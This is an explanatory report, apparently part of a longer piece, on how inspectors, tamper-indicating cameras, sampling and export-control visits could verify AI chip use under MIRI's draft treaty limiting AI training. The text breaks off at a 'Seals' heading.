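# Verifying how AI chips are used: inspectors, cameras, power and heat measurements, and reruns of declared work

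## What the treaty draft asks inspectors to verify

Chip-use verification means establishing what a set of AI chips is computing without trusting their owner. So far it exists only in laboratory experiments and design papers. The idea comes from arms control, where states accept limits on condition that they can check one another. A treaty limiting AI development would also need such checks, and most of them would have to happen inside data centers, the buildings that house thousands of AI chips.

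The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted such a treaty. Its researchers think that AI far smarter than humans, built with present methods, would probably cause human extinction. One version is on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Article VII of that version covers chip use. A longer version with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), followed that November.

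Both versions would stop large-scale training of new AI models but let people keep using existing ones. This is hard to verify because the same chips do both jobs. The operator, meaning the company or state that runs the data center and has to show that it complies, switches between them by loading different software, which changes nothing on the outside of a rack. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, judged that data center inspections would probably catch unauthorized training only if the chips kept some form of activity log.

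### The machines and their two jobs

An AI chip is a processor specialized for multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what an AI model does. The usual standard of comparison is Nvidia's H100. *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second and its power rating as 700 watts. Each operation, called a FLOP, is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers. FLOP is also the unit for the total size of a computing job, while a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

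Manufacturers commonly mount eight H100s in one server, together with ordinary processors, storage and fans, and operators stack servers in racks. Two kinds of network connect the racks. Engineers call one the east-west or back-end network, which carries traffic between chips inside the site, and the other the north-south or front-end network, which carries traffic to and from the outside world (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*).

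A model is a very long list of numbers called weights, and training sets those numbers. The chips run the model on a batch of data, measure how far its output is from the target, calculate a small correction to every weight, apply the corrections and repeat with the next batch. When thousands of chips share a training run, they have to combine their corrections continually, which keeps the east-west network busy. Inference is the use of a finished model. The chips compute an answer to each request with the weights held fixed, and a small group of chips can usually do this without exchanging data with the rest of the site. Scher and colleagues note that with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much higher bandwidth than inference, which is one of the few physical differences an inspector can use to tell them apart.

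Training and inference are easier to tell apart in the treaty draft's definitions than in the physical behavior of the chips. Article II of the draft in *If Anyone Builds It* defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, expressly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and then learns from the ones that scored well. Producing the attempts is inference that differs from permitted inference only in its purpose, so a prohibited run can look like permitted work for much of its duration.

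### Article VII

Under Article VII, parties accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at declared sites, which are the data centers whose chips they have reported and opened to monitoring. The inspectorate is called the ISIA in the web draft and the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) in the November report. It may use six groups of methods: in-person inspectors; tamper-proof cameras; measurements of power, heat and network traffic; on-chip mechanisms, including retrofitted ones; the operator's declaration of its workloads (which programs ran on which chips); and reruns of declared workloads to check whether the declarations are accurate. The list is open-ended, and the inspectorate can revise it.

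The stated aim of verification is to ensure that chips are not used for anything prohibited, especially large-scale training. Inspectors don't need to learn what the chips are doing if they can rule out prohibited uses. Declared sites will hold company secrets, users' data and in some cases military work, so a footnote to the article limits the inspectorate to the information it needs.

Article VII also requires operators to power off any hardware about which the inspectorate judges it cannot get sufficient assurance. Inspectors or other approved means must then keep confirming that the hardware stays off. The operator therefore bears the burden of proof, and better verification allows more hardware to keep running. The drafters expect the rule to apply early on. Scher and colleagues write that current technology likely has security holes that would let chip owners bypass remote monitoring,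 so chips would need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until the technology matures. Article VII attaches no figure to "sufficient assurance", so an inspectorate would have to decide what chance of missing a violation is acceptable, and that choice would affect which hardware must be shut down.

The inspectorate can also restrict how the chips operate. It may cap the bandwidth between chips, or slow their communication, so that they can serve a model but are too poorly connected to train one. It may also separate inference from training by limiting how fast the chips calculate or move data in and out of memory. Restricting numerical precision helps to separate AI from other computing, because AI models tolerate coarse 8- or 16-bit numbers while many scientific simulations need finer ones. Each restriction burdens the operator, and it is far from clear that a bandwidth cap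 would still work against training methods designed around it. The draft's research restrictions and commentary both treat new ways of training across poorly connected chips as a threat to the treaty.

Of the six groups, on-chip mechanisms would in principle reveal the most, because the chip would sign a record of what it ran. They are also the furthest from being usable against a determined state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which individual researchers on small budgets defeated the hardware security of leading companies, and warns that fixing design flaws could mean replacing millions of chips. Scher and colleagues, relying on an outside estimate from 2024, put robust versions two to five years away. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on the other five groups.

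The two drafts differ on who checks chip use and where reruns take place. In the web draft, the ISIA verifies chip use. The November report drops those words from Article VII, and elsewhere has the parties monitor the chips while the CTB coordinates. For training runs large enough to need permission, the November report requires inspectors from both the United States and China to be present and to approve in writing. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a run is approved if the ISIA does not respond within thirty days, though the ISIA can ask for more time. The web draft puts reruns "at an ISIA facility", which implies that operators would send code, data and weights to a building the inspectorate controls. The November report requires only that the CTB coordinate reruns, which leaves room for a jointly guarded set of computers at the operator's own site. This looser wording is probably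 more workable, since the same report forbids inspectors of monitored training runs to carry data out of the facility.

The November text also adds remote deactivation, which lets the Executive Council, at first consisting of the United States and China, disable chips from afar if nobody can verify compliance. But it loosens inspection at sensitive sites, such as those of militaries and intelligence agencies, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if parties came to see it as unfair. With fewer inspectors, these sites would also depend more on sensors that nobody has yet tested against a hostile operator.

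### The thresholds

The draft treaty regulates training runs by how many FLOP they use. An operator may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without reporting it. From 10^22 up to 10^24 FLOP, the operator must report the run in advance, hand over the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, give supervised access to the data, and accept monitoring. Training above 10^24 FLOP is prohibited. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement, many of which exceeded 10^24 FLOP in their original training.

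MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limits are set in training FLOP rather than by what a model can do. Developers can estimate training FLOP before they start, and outsiders can check the total, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late. However, FLOP tracks ability only roughly, and MIRI calls the choice of 10^24 FLOP as a limit a gamble. By one estimate that MIRI cites, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and MIRI suspects the true rate is faster. At threefold, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match one of 9 × 10^24 today.

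The 10^24 threshold matters for verification because it is low enough that a mid-sized company could pay for a training run that reaches it. MIRI estimates that such a run costs around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 and count between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by mid-2025.

The third threshold is for hardware. Any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s has to be at a declared site. The treaty measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, so that newer and older chips can be compared. Three eight-chip servers in the same building exceed the limit, and chips in separate places can also exceed it together if the links between them are fast enough. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university lab. The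 limit comes from a calculation in the notes to If Anyone Builds It's *Article V*, in which sixteen H100s, used efficiently, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone below the hardware limit could therefore do a reportable run in secret, but a prohibited one would be very slow.

### Four questions

Whether chip use is compliant is too broad a question to test, so Baker and colleagues split it into four narrower questions that together cover every way of cheating.

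Are the declared uses described truthfully? An operator might declare a week of inference on chips that in fact spent the week training.

Inspectors have to check whether the declared uses are permitted, because an honest declaration can still describe a use that breaks the rules. For example, an operator might report a fine-tuning run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on an old model and hope that nobody compares it with the 10^23 limit.

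Are there undeclared uses at declared sites? The operator gives a true account of most of its chips and leaves out the rest.

One question is whether there are undeclared sites, such as a hidden data center or chips scattered over many small ones. Article VII hardly addresses this, but the treaty's other articles cover it through tracking of chip production, intelligence work and inspections at short notice.

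If the answers are, in order, "truthful", "permitted", "no" and "no", then no violation has taken place. A rational cheater would exploit whichever question the inspectorate answers worst, so the whole system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. Baker and colleagues add the caveat that a cheater could split a violation into pieces, each small enough to escape detection under a different question.

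The second question is easy to answer for training, where inspectors compare a verified total with a threshold and check the methods used. It is much harder for inference. Scher and colleagues set the difficulty aside, arguing that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. MIRI had already cast doubt on that premise when it wrote about its thresholds and mentioned anecdotal evidence of AI significantly accelerating work inside AI companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists automatic screening of all prompts and outputs for forbidden research as one option. Inspectors who did this would need to read, or have a trusted machine scan, the material that Article VII's narrow aim would let them leave unexamined.

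Baker and colleagues designed their framework for violations that occupy thousands of chips for several months, but the treaty also prohibits much smaller runs. Two thousand H100s working efficiently for two months would do about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may fail to tell small violations from statistical noise. So a method they found could answer one of the four questions may not do so for runs near the treaty's limit.

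The table matches the methods in Article VII to the four questions. The entries for network taps, sensors, on-chip mechanisms and reruns follow Baker and colleagues. The entries for inspectors and cameras are based on the roles the treaty gives them.

| Method | Declared uses truthful? | Declared uses permitted? | Undeclared uses at declared sites? | Undeclared sites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-person inspectors | Indirectly, by guarding the checking equipment | Yes, by reviewing code and data | In part: can confirm that chips are off | In part: can notice missing chips |
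| Cameras | Indirectly, as above | No | Indirectly: can show interference with chips or cables | In part: can show chips leaving |
| Power and heat measurements | In part | No | Yes | No |
| Network taps | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| On-chip mechanisms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if chips refuse unapproved work |
| Workload declarations | Supply the claim to test | Supply the facts to judge | Supply the baseline | No |
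| Reruns | Yes | In part: the same trusted chips can test a declared model | No | No |

Reruns and power measurements complement each other. A rerun can expose a false declaration, but it can't detect work the operator never declared. Power meters register undeclared work along with everything else, though their readings don't show what the work was.

### A reference site

This report uses an imaginary data center, the reference site, to compare these methods in numbers. It has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each of which does 10^15 useful FLOP per second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

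The treaty's example implies a speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, because sixteen chips reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, or about 631,000 seconds. The example is based on H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their theoretical maximum speed. An H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, but the treaty counts 8-bit operations in full, so using lower-precision numbers doesn't let an operator do more operations under the limit. Chips that are used less efficiently would be slower, and inference is usually less efficient. Epoch AI uses 10% of peak speed as a rough figure for chips serving a chatbot.

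The power figure is a rougher estimate. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses, which gives 1.45 kilowatts for a 700-watt H100. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that an eight-H100 server drew at most about 8.4 kilowatts in training, below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. With the same allowance for cooling and other losses, that is 1.2 kilowatts per chip. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the reference site draws 140 megawatts.

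A site of this size was the largest in the world in September 2024, but it is no longer unusual. Epoch AI lists a site with about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 and projected sites with a million or more later in the year. The gap in power is similar. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at the largest site can draw about 1,037 megawatts, before cooling.

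The whole reference site does 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP per second. It passes the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 100 seconds and the limit on further training of old models in 17 minutes. It reaches 10^24 FLOP, where training becomes prohibited, in about 2.8 hours. At the same efficiency, the site of 760,000 would get there in about 22 minutes, so an inspector who visited either site once a day could miss the entire violation.

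An operator could also carry out the run slowly on a small share of the site's chips. The reference site can do 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP is 0.4% of that. It would take 386 chips, or about 48 servers, working through the month while the other 99.6% of the site did the declared work.

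## In-person inspectors

Inspectors can check the physical facts that the other methods depend on, such as how many chips the site holds, how the operator has wired them together and whether anyone has interfered with the monitoring equipment. They couldn't tell that those 48 servers were training a prohibited model, because the servers would look exactly like the other 12,452 at the reference site.

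Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments could begin physical inspections immediately if they agreed to admit one another's inspectors, while most verification methods need years of research first. They add that such access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

### The first visit

An inspection begins with a register of the site's chips, which inspectors compare with their own count. Article V of the treaty draft gives each party 120 days to submit a register for its declared sites. The register lists the chips' location, type and quantity, the connections between them and, where they exist, serial numbers. Each party has to update its register at least every 90 days.

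Serial numbers alone do not always show how chips reached a site. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes a rack of restricted Nvidia chips that a Chinese company had pledged as collateral for a loan. Reporters entered the rack's serial number into a public warranty database and learned which Taiwanese company had built it. They could not learn who had bought it or how it reached Shanghai, because the manufacturer declined to say. Article V lets the inspectorate demand chain-of-custody records when chips move, which would provide this information for later transfers but not for chips sold before the treaty.

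Labels can also mislead. Around the end of 2024, Nvidia asked two server makers, Supermicro and Dell, to spot-check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. Five chip smugglers said Supermicro's checks had not caught them, according to Liberal.gr's *Nvidia*, a Greek summary of reporting by The Information. These were commercial checks on private buyers, who have far fewer resources than a state. Inspectors would do better to have each chip identify itself electronically with a secret key stored inside it. But MIRI warns that current chips are not built to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key, so inspectors would still need to open and examine some of the servers.

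Inspectors next compare the building plans with the building. They walk every floor, looking for rooms missing from the plans and for power cables or cooling pipes that lead somewhere unexplained. The 386 chips of the slow prohibited run would fill about a dozen racks, at four servers to a rack, and fit in a large office. They would draw about 540 kilowatts, so the office would need heavy cabling and substantial cooling, which are harder to hide than the servers.

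Arms-control inspectors have used plans in this way before. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged site coordinates and diagrams. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, publishes guidelines for designing facilities that are easy to inspect. Article V includes a modest measure of this kind, a request that parties avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. That would leave inspectors fewer machines to rule out, though Scher and colleagues concede that mixed sites are common and that separating them may cause more inconvenience than it saves.

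The inspectors then count the servers. If reading the labels on one server takes a minute, a full count of 12,500 servers would take one person 208 hours, or 26 working days. A team of ten could finish within three days. Opening the servers takes much longer, so the inspectors would open only a random selection. They would compare the chips inside with the register and look for extra network cards, undeclared cables and signs of tampering.

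Finally, the inspectors install and test the monitoring equipment. It makes sense to do this after the count, since they need to know which cables and rooms the equipment has to cover. To test a power meter, for example, they could have the operator switch off a known group of servers and see whether the reading falls by the right amount.

Later visits keep the register accurate. Under Article V, a party must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, the inspectorate must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. Broken chips count as working ones until the inspectorate has certified their destruction. Handling them could become a large part of the inspectors' job. If the operator of the reference site replaced 5% of its chips a year, about 14 chips would come off the register every day, and each would need guarded storage until someone supervised its destruction.

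### How many servers to open

Random selection lets inspectors draw conclusions about a whole site from a small sample. Suppose a fraction p of the chips has a fault an inspector would recognize, such as a serial number that does not match the register or an undeclared cable. If inspectors pick n chips independently at random, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of finding at least one fault is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

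If all n chips are clean, inspectors can use the formula in reverse to estimate an upper limit on p. They find the value of p that would give a clean result only 5% of the time by setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If p were higher, the chance of seeing n clean chips in a row would be below 5%, which statisticians express as 95% confidence that p is below 3/n.

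Three hundred clean checks therefore put the faulty fraction below 1%. At the reference site, 1% is 1,000 chips, more than twice what the slow prohibited run needs. To rule out faults on as many as 386 chips, or 0.386% of the site, the inspectors need 775 clean checks.

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed because it allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice. Real inspectors would set aside each chip they had checked, so every clean chip they removed would raise the share of faulty chips among the rest. If D of a site's N chips are faulty, a sample of n chips misses any given faulty chip with probability 1 − n/N, and misses all D with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. For 386 faulty chips among 100,000, this correction reduces the requirement from 775 checks to 772. It matters much more when there are few faulty chips and inspectors have to sample a large share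 of the site.

Inspectors who open a server see all eight of its chips, so the server is a better sampling unit than the chip. The table shows how many of the reference site's 12,500 servers they would have to open for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty server.

| Servers with a fault | Share of the site | Simple formula | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 10% | 29 | 29 |
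| 125 | 1% | 299 | 295 |
| 48 | 0.38% | 779 | 755 |
| 8 | 0.064% | 4,680 | about 3,900 |
| 1 | 0.008% | more than the site holds | 11,875 |

The third row is the one that matters for the treaty. If two inspectors need half an hour to examine a server, ten pairs could examine 755 servers in about five working days. That is feasible for a first inspection, although the operator would have to take 6% of its servers out of service in turn. Routine visits would probably be smaller. A visit that covers 100 random servers has a 32% chance of finding at least one of the 48, and six such visits have a 90% chance if the fault stays in place throughout.

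These figures assume that inspectors always recognize a change. If an adversary disguised the changes well enough that inspectors noticed only half of them, the sample would have to double to about 1,500 servers. If inspectors could not recognize the changes at all, no sample would be large enough. Nobody has published a trial in which inspectors tried to find deliberately disguised changes to AI servers, so the recognition rate is the least certain number in the calculation.

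The selection also has to be random, because an operator who could predict or influence it would keep the faults out of the sample. One safeguard is for each side to write down a number and seal it in an envelope after the operator has handed over the register. The two sides then open the envelopes together and use the sum to pick entries from the register, so neither controls the result. Every server on the register is equally likely to be picked, so the operator gains nothing by choosing a particular hiding place. A server missing from the register can't be picked, so the check of the floors has to come first.

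### What inspectors cannot see

A careful inspection can confirm that the declared chips are present, that their number and wiring match the register, and that the seals and monitoring equipment are intact. Inspectors can also confirm that hardware is off, as Article VII's shutdown rule requires, by disconnecting its power and watching it.

An inspection cannot establish what a running chip is computing. Inspectors could ask to see a list of the programs in use, but the operator's own software would generate it. Finding out what a chip computed last week is even harder. Uranium leaves particles on surfaces that IAEA inspectors can collect with a cloth years later, but a finished training run leaves no comparable trace on the chips. Inspectors cannot recover what nobody recorded at the time, which is why Wasil and colleagues put so much weight on activity logs.

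Inspectors indirectly help verify how chips are used when they review the code of a monitored training run before approving it. Someone still has to show that the chips run the approved code, which inspectors can't do by watching a rack.

### What earlier treaties managed

States have accepted intrusive inspections of things they care about at least as much as data centers. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START I. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans producing or possessing chemical weapons, states have declared 97 production facilities for inspection and verifiably destroyed most of them. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

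The IAEA is the closest model for inspecting AI chips, because it lets states keep using a dangerous technology for peaceful purposes on condition that inspectors can check how they use it. START I is better evidence that rivals will admit each other's inspectors to military sites. But its inspectors had an easier job than chip inspectors would, because missiles are large and few, and their range and payload change little between visits. An H100 chip fits in one hand, and the operator can change what it does by loading new software.

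The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile production sites, with permanent monitoring at the gates. Inspectors could weigh large vehicles as they left, and in some cases x-ray them, but could not enter the trucks or the site. Similarly, guards at a data center's gate could notice a rack leaving, since a modern one can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, but they would learn very little about how it had been used. Scher and colleagues conclude that reasonable assurance probably requires some combination of inspectors, cameras and on-chip mechanisms inside the building.

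Domestic regulators go further and leave inspectors on site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are present. Resident inspectors at a data center would remove the travel delay. However, the power plant and slaughterhouse inspectors work for the government that licenses the business, so the business can't accuse them of working for a foreign rival.

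### Visits under export rules

The closest thing to AI data center inspections in current policy is the checks made under US export controls. These checks are mainly meant to find out whether chips have reached a forbidden buyer, which is easier than finding out what the chips are computing. Even so, the United States has proposed visits several times without making them a general requirement.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a program that would let approved data centers abroad receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the data centers might have to accept on-site compliance reviews. One purpose of the reviews was to guard against misuse, according to WTTL's *Data Center Validated End User Program*. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 removed the program, according to Holland & Knight's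 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The new rule relies on licenses and on checks of customers' ownership. It requires a license for chips going to data centers that supply more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered or with parent companies in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 758 H100s. An exporter must obtain information about the data center's customer checks, and much of it comes from the data center itself. The rule is open for public comment until January 19, 2027.

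A draft US rule from early 2026 could have required US export control officers to visit installations of up to 200,000 chips, according to The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* described on-site inspections as a condition for buyers of medium-sized installations. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

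The rule for exporting H200-class chips to China, in force since January 2026, uses sampling before the chips are exported. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an independent American laboratory tests each shipment and may do so by testing a representative sample that it chooses itself. The test confirms the chips' capabilities, but not where they go or how they are used later. However, BIS reserves the right to check exporters' certifications by any method it considers appropriate.

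A bill now in Congress, the Chip Security Act, could bring visits back. It would require a way to confirm where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the bill could become law without leading to any visits. The version that a House committee passed in March refers to "periodic on-site audits or inventories", as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman objects that this wording doesn't require visits to be random or short-notice, and that a predictable visit gives a smuggler time to prepare. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to a treaty.

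The bill was not yet law as of December 4, 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress still had to pass.

### Delay and refusal

A short-notice inspection works only if the inspectors arrive before the evidence is gone. Article V suggests that teams should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. In 12 hours the reference site can do 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the limit for a whole training run. An operator could also stop a prohibited program within seconds of hearing that a team had landed. Short notice therefore does little to catch prohibited computing in progress, but it is more useful for detecting physical changes, because a dozen racks and their cabling take time to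 remove.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows longer delays. Under its challenge inspection procedure, one state can demand an inspection of a site in another state where it suspects a violation. The inspected state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the site. The reference site could do 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. A treaty on AI chips would need much shorter deadlines, or equipment already in place that keeps recording while the two sides argue over access.

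Under Article III of the treaty draft in the November report, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections and makes proactive decisions by consensus, which appears to let the United States or China block a challenge inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this weakness by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. But a strong right to inspect is not enough if states are reluctant to use it, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

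Access can also end. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's nuclear forces under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Article VII's shutdown rule is a sensible default when access ends, but the inspectorate also needs access to confirm that the chips are off. Even with full cooperation, the parties would have to agree on how many visits to allow each year. Disagreement over that number helped prevent a complete nuclear test ban in 1963.

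### Inspectors as spies

An inspector who can open any server can also learn things unrelated to the treaty, including who the customers are, how the operator has designed its network and where it stores its model weights. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff. States believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure, and Harack and colleagues treat this as the central political obstacle to some agreements. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work.

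The fear has some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, which Iraq had long alleged. The stakes would be higher at a data center in one respect, because a model's weights fit on a few storage devices and a thief who copied them would have the finished model. An operator enforcing the November report's ban on carrying data out would probably want to search the inspectors and take apart some of their equipment to check for transmitters.

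The usual compromise is managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out in detail. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off its computers and limit inspectors to rooms that they choose at random. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. A data center could easily adapt most of these measures. The operator could cover labels that name customers, turn off screens and escort the inspectors throughout.

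Managed access weakens verification when it keeps inspectors away from servers. Suppose the operator of the reference site may exclude 1% of its servers for secrecy. That is 125 servers, more than twice as many as the slow prohibited run needs. If all the faults are in the excluded servers, inspectors can open every other server without finding any. An exclusion is safe only if the inspectorate has another way to check those servers or can confirm that they are off. Article VII's lighter rules for military and intelligence sites carry the same risk on a larger scale.

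Harack and colleagues propose installing purpose-built verification hardware and running sensitive checks in a data center that both sides have verified. This would reduce the need for inspectors and limit what each one sees in daily operation. Inspectors would still have to examine the hardware when it arrived and return to check it for tampering.

### Who the inspectors are

Mixed-nationality teams address the problem that neither side trusts a report written by the other. If an American and a Chinese inspector examine the same server and sign the same form, neither government can easily dismiss the result. Each inspector can also see what the other photographs or writes down. The drawbacks are that the inspectorate needs more people, every sensitive site has to admit citizens of a rival state, and two inspectors who disagree may produce no finding. Inspectors from neutral countries would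 cause less alarm, but the two governments might then trust the result less.

States usually keep some say over which inspectors may enter. They can use it to keep out known intelligence officers, but also to weaken an inspection without refusing it. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in the country, as its agreement with the agency allowed. A treaty could limit the number of rejections or require an equally expert replacement within days, though a state determined to obstruct could still cause delays in other ways.

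Expertise may be the scarcer resource for AI inspections. The people who know best what the inside of an AI server should look like mostly work for chip makers, server makers and data center operators, and inspectors may hope to return to those companies. An operator could therefore influence inspectors with the prospect of a job, in addition to the bribes and threats available to a state. Pairing inspectors, rotating them between sites and assigning them at random all make it harder to win over one person. But rotation also leaves inspectors less familiar with each site, and someone who has spent a year at a site is more likely to notice that a cable has moved.

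The inspectors' workload depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. If an operator split the reference site into twenty buildings of 5,000 chips each, the inspectors could still open about 755 servers in total, but they would have to check twenty sets of plans and install twenty sets of equipment. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train models across scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need checking too. Article V partly addresses this by letting the inspectorate order a party to consolidate its chips into fewer buildings when the inspectorate cannot monitor them all.

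Even a well-staffed team of inspectors would leave most of the site unwatched most of the time. Two resident inspectors at the reference site would each have to cover 6,250 servers, and a crew could rewire 48 of those in a night. A correct count on Monday is only weak evidence of the site's state on Thursday unless cameras and seals can show that nobody touched the hardware in between.

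## Cameras and seals

Cameras and seals keep an inspector's count valid until the next visit. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* describes it as a chain of verification over time, which ends once someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras.

### What "tamper-proof" can mean

Article VII of If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lists "tamper-proof cameras", but engineers can't make a camera tamper-proof. The operator owns the building, supplies the electricity and has months to work on defeating the cameras. It can always smash a camera, and a state with a good laboratory may be able to open one. The IAEA, whose cameras the draft cites as a precedent, describes its housings as "tamper-indicating". Like the more common term "tamper-evident", this means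 that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find.

A passive trace is damage to the housing that someone has to come and see. Active protection uses a sensor inside the housing that reacts when someone opens it, typically by erasing the camera's secret keys. Without those keys, the camera can't produce images that pass the inspectorate's checks, so the inspectorate can detect the tampering remotely. Scher and Thiergart mention an enclosure for AI chips that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof enclosures for whole servers among the equipment that still has to be designed and manufactured.

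Inspectors can use tamper evidence to learn when a camera is no longer reliable, but not to recover what happened afterward. Tamper evidence deters an operator only if interference carries a penalty. Article VII's shutdown rule could provide one, since an operator whose camera stopped working might have to shut down every rack it covered.

### From the lens to the reviewer

The best-documented example is the IAEA's Next Generation Surveillance System. At the end of 2024, the IAEA had 1,359 cameras, including older models, working or ready for use at 231 facilities in 33 states, or about six per facility. It also shared the use of 411 cameras belonging to national or regional authorities.

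Inside the housing, a protected core holds the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic keys. The sensor is in the core because otherwise someone could feed false pictures into the electronics behind it. Cameras of this type usually take still images at set intervals. The camera adds the time and a running number to each image, then signs the result by computing a code from it and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If someone changes one pixel or the time stamp, the check fails, and a missing number shows that someone has deleted an image.

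The camera also encrypts its images so that a person who copies the files can't view them. Long-lasting batteries keep it running if the outside power fails. Without them, an operator could turn off every camera in the building by opening a circuit breaker, then claim it was an accident.

The images then either stay at the site until an inspector collects them or go to the IAEA over a network. By the end of 2024, 167 facilities had remote transmission. It reduces the need for visits and reveals faults early, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). With local storage, a camera could fail the day after a visit and nobody would know until the next one.

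Someone has to compare the images with what the operator declared, and software now does part of this work. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorized deep learning software to review images at seven facilities in Canada and had validated it for one in Japan. The IAEA reports that the software substantially reduces inspectors' review time, but it doesn't say by how much or how often the software misses events. At a workshop in January 2025, the IAEA noted that advances in AI could undermine its safeguards. One worry is convincing fake footage, although a forger would still need the camera's key to sign it.

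The equipment rarely fails. The IAEA puts the availability of its cameras, electronic seals and other field instruments above 99.9%, defining availability as one minus the ratio of failures to uses. If 99.9% were instead the share of time each camera worked, each would be out for almost nine hours a year, and a site with 400 cameras would have a one-in-three chance of at least one being down at any moment.

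Duplicate cameras reduce this problem. If two cameras cover the same spot and each is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the other, both are down for about 30 seconds a year. But cameras that share a cable, a software bug or a hostile operator don't fail independently. For this reason, the IAEA uses "dual" systems at some sites, pairing measures that a single cause is unlikely to defeat together. It recently approved one for a storage facility in Brazil.

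### Seals

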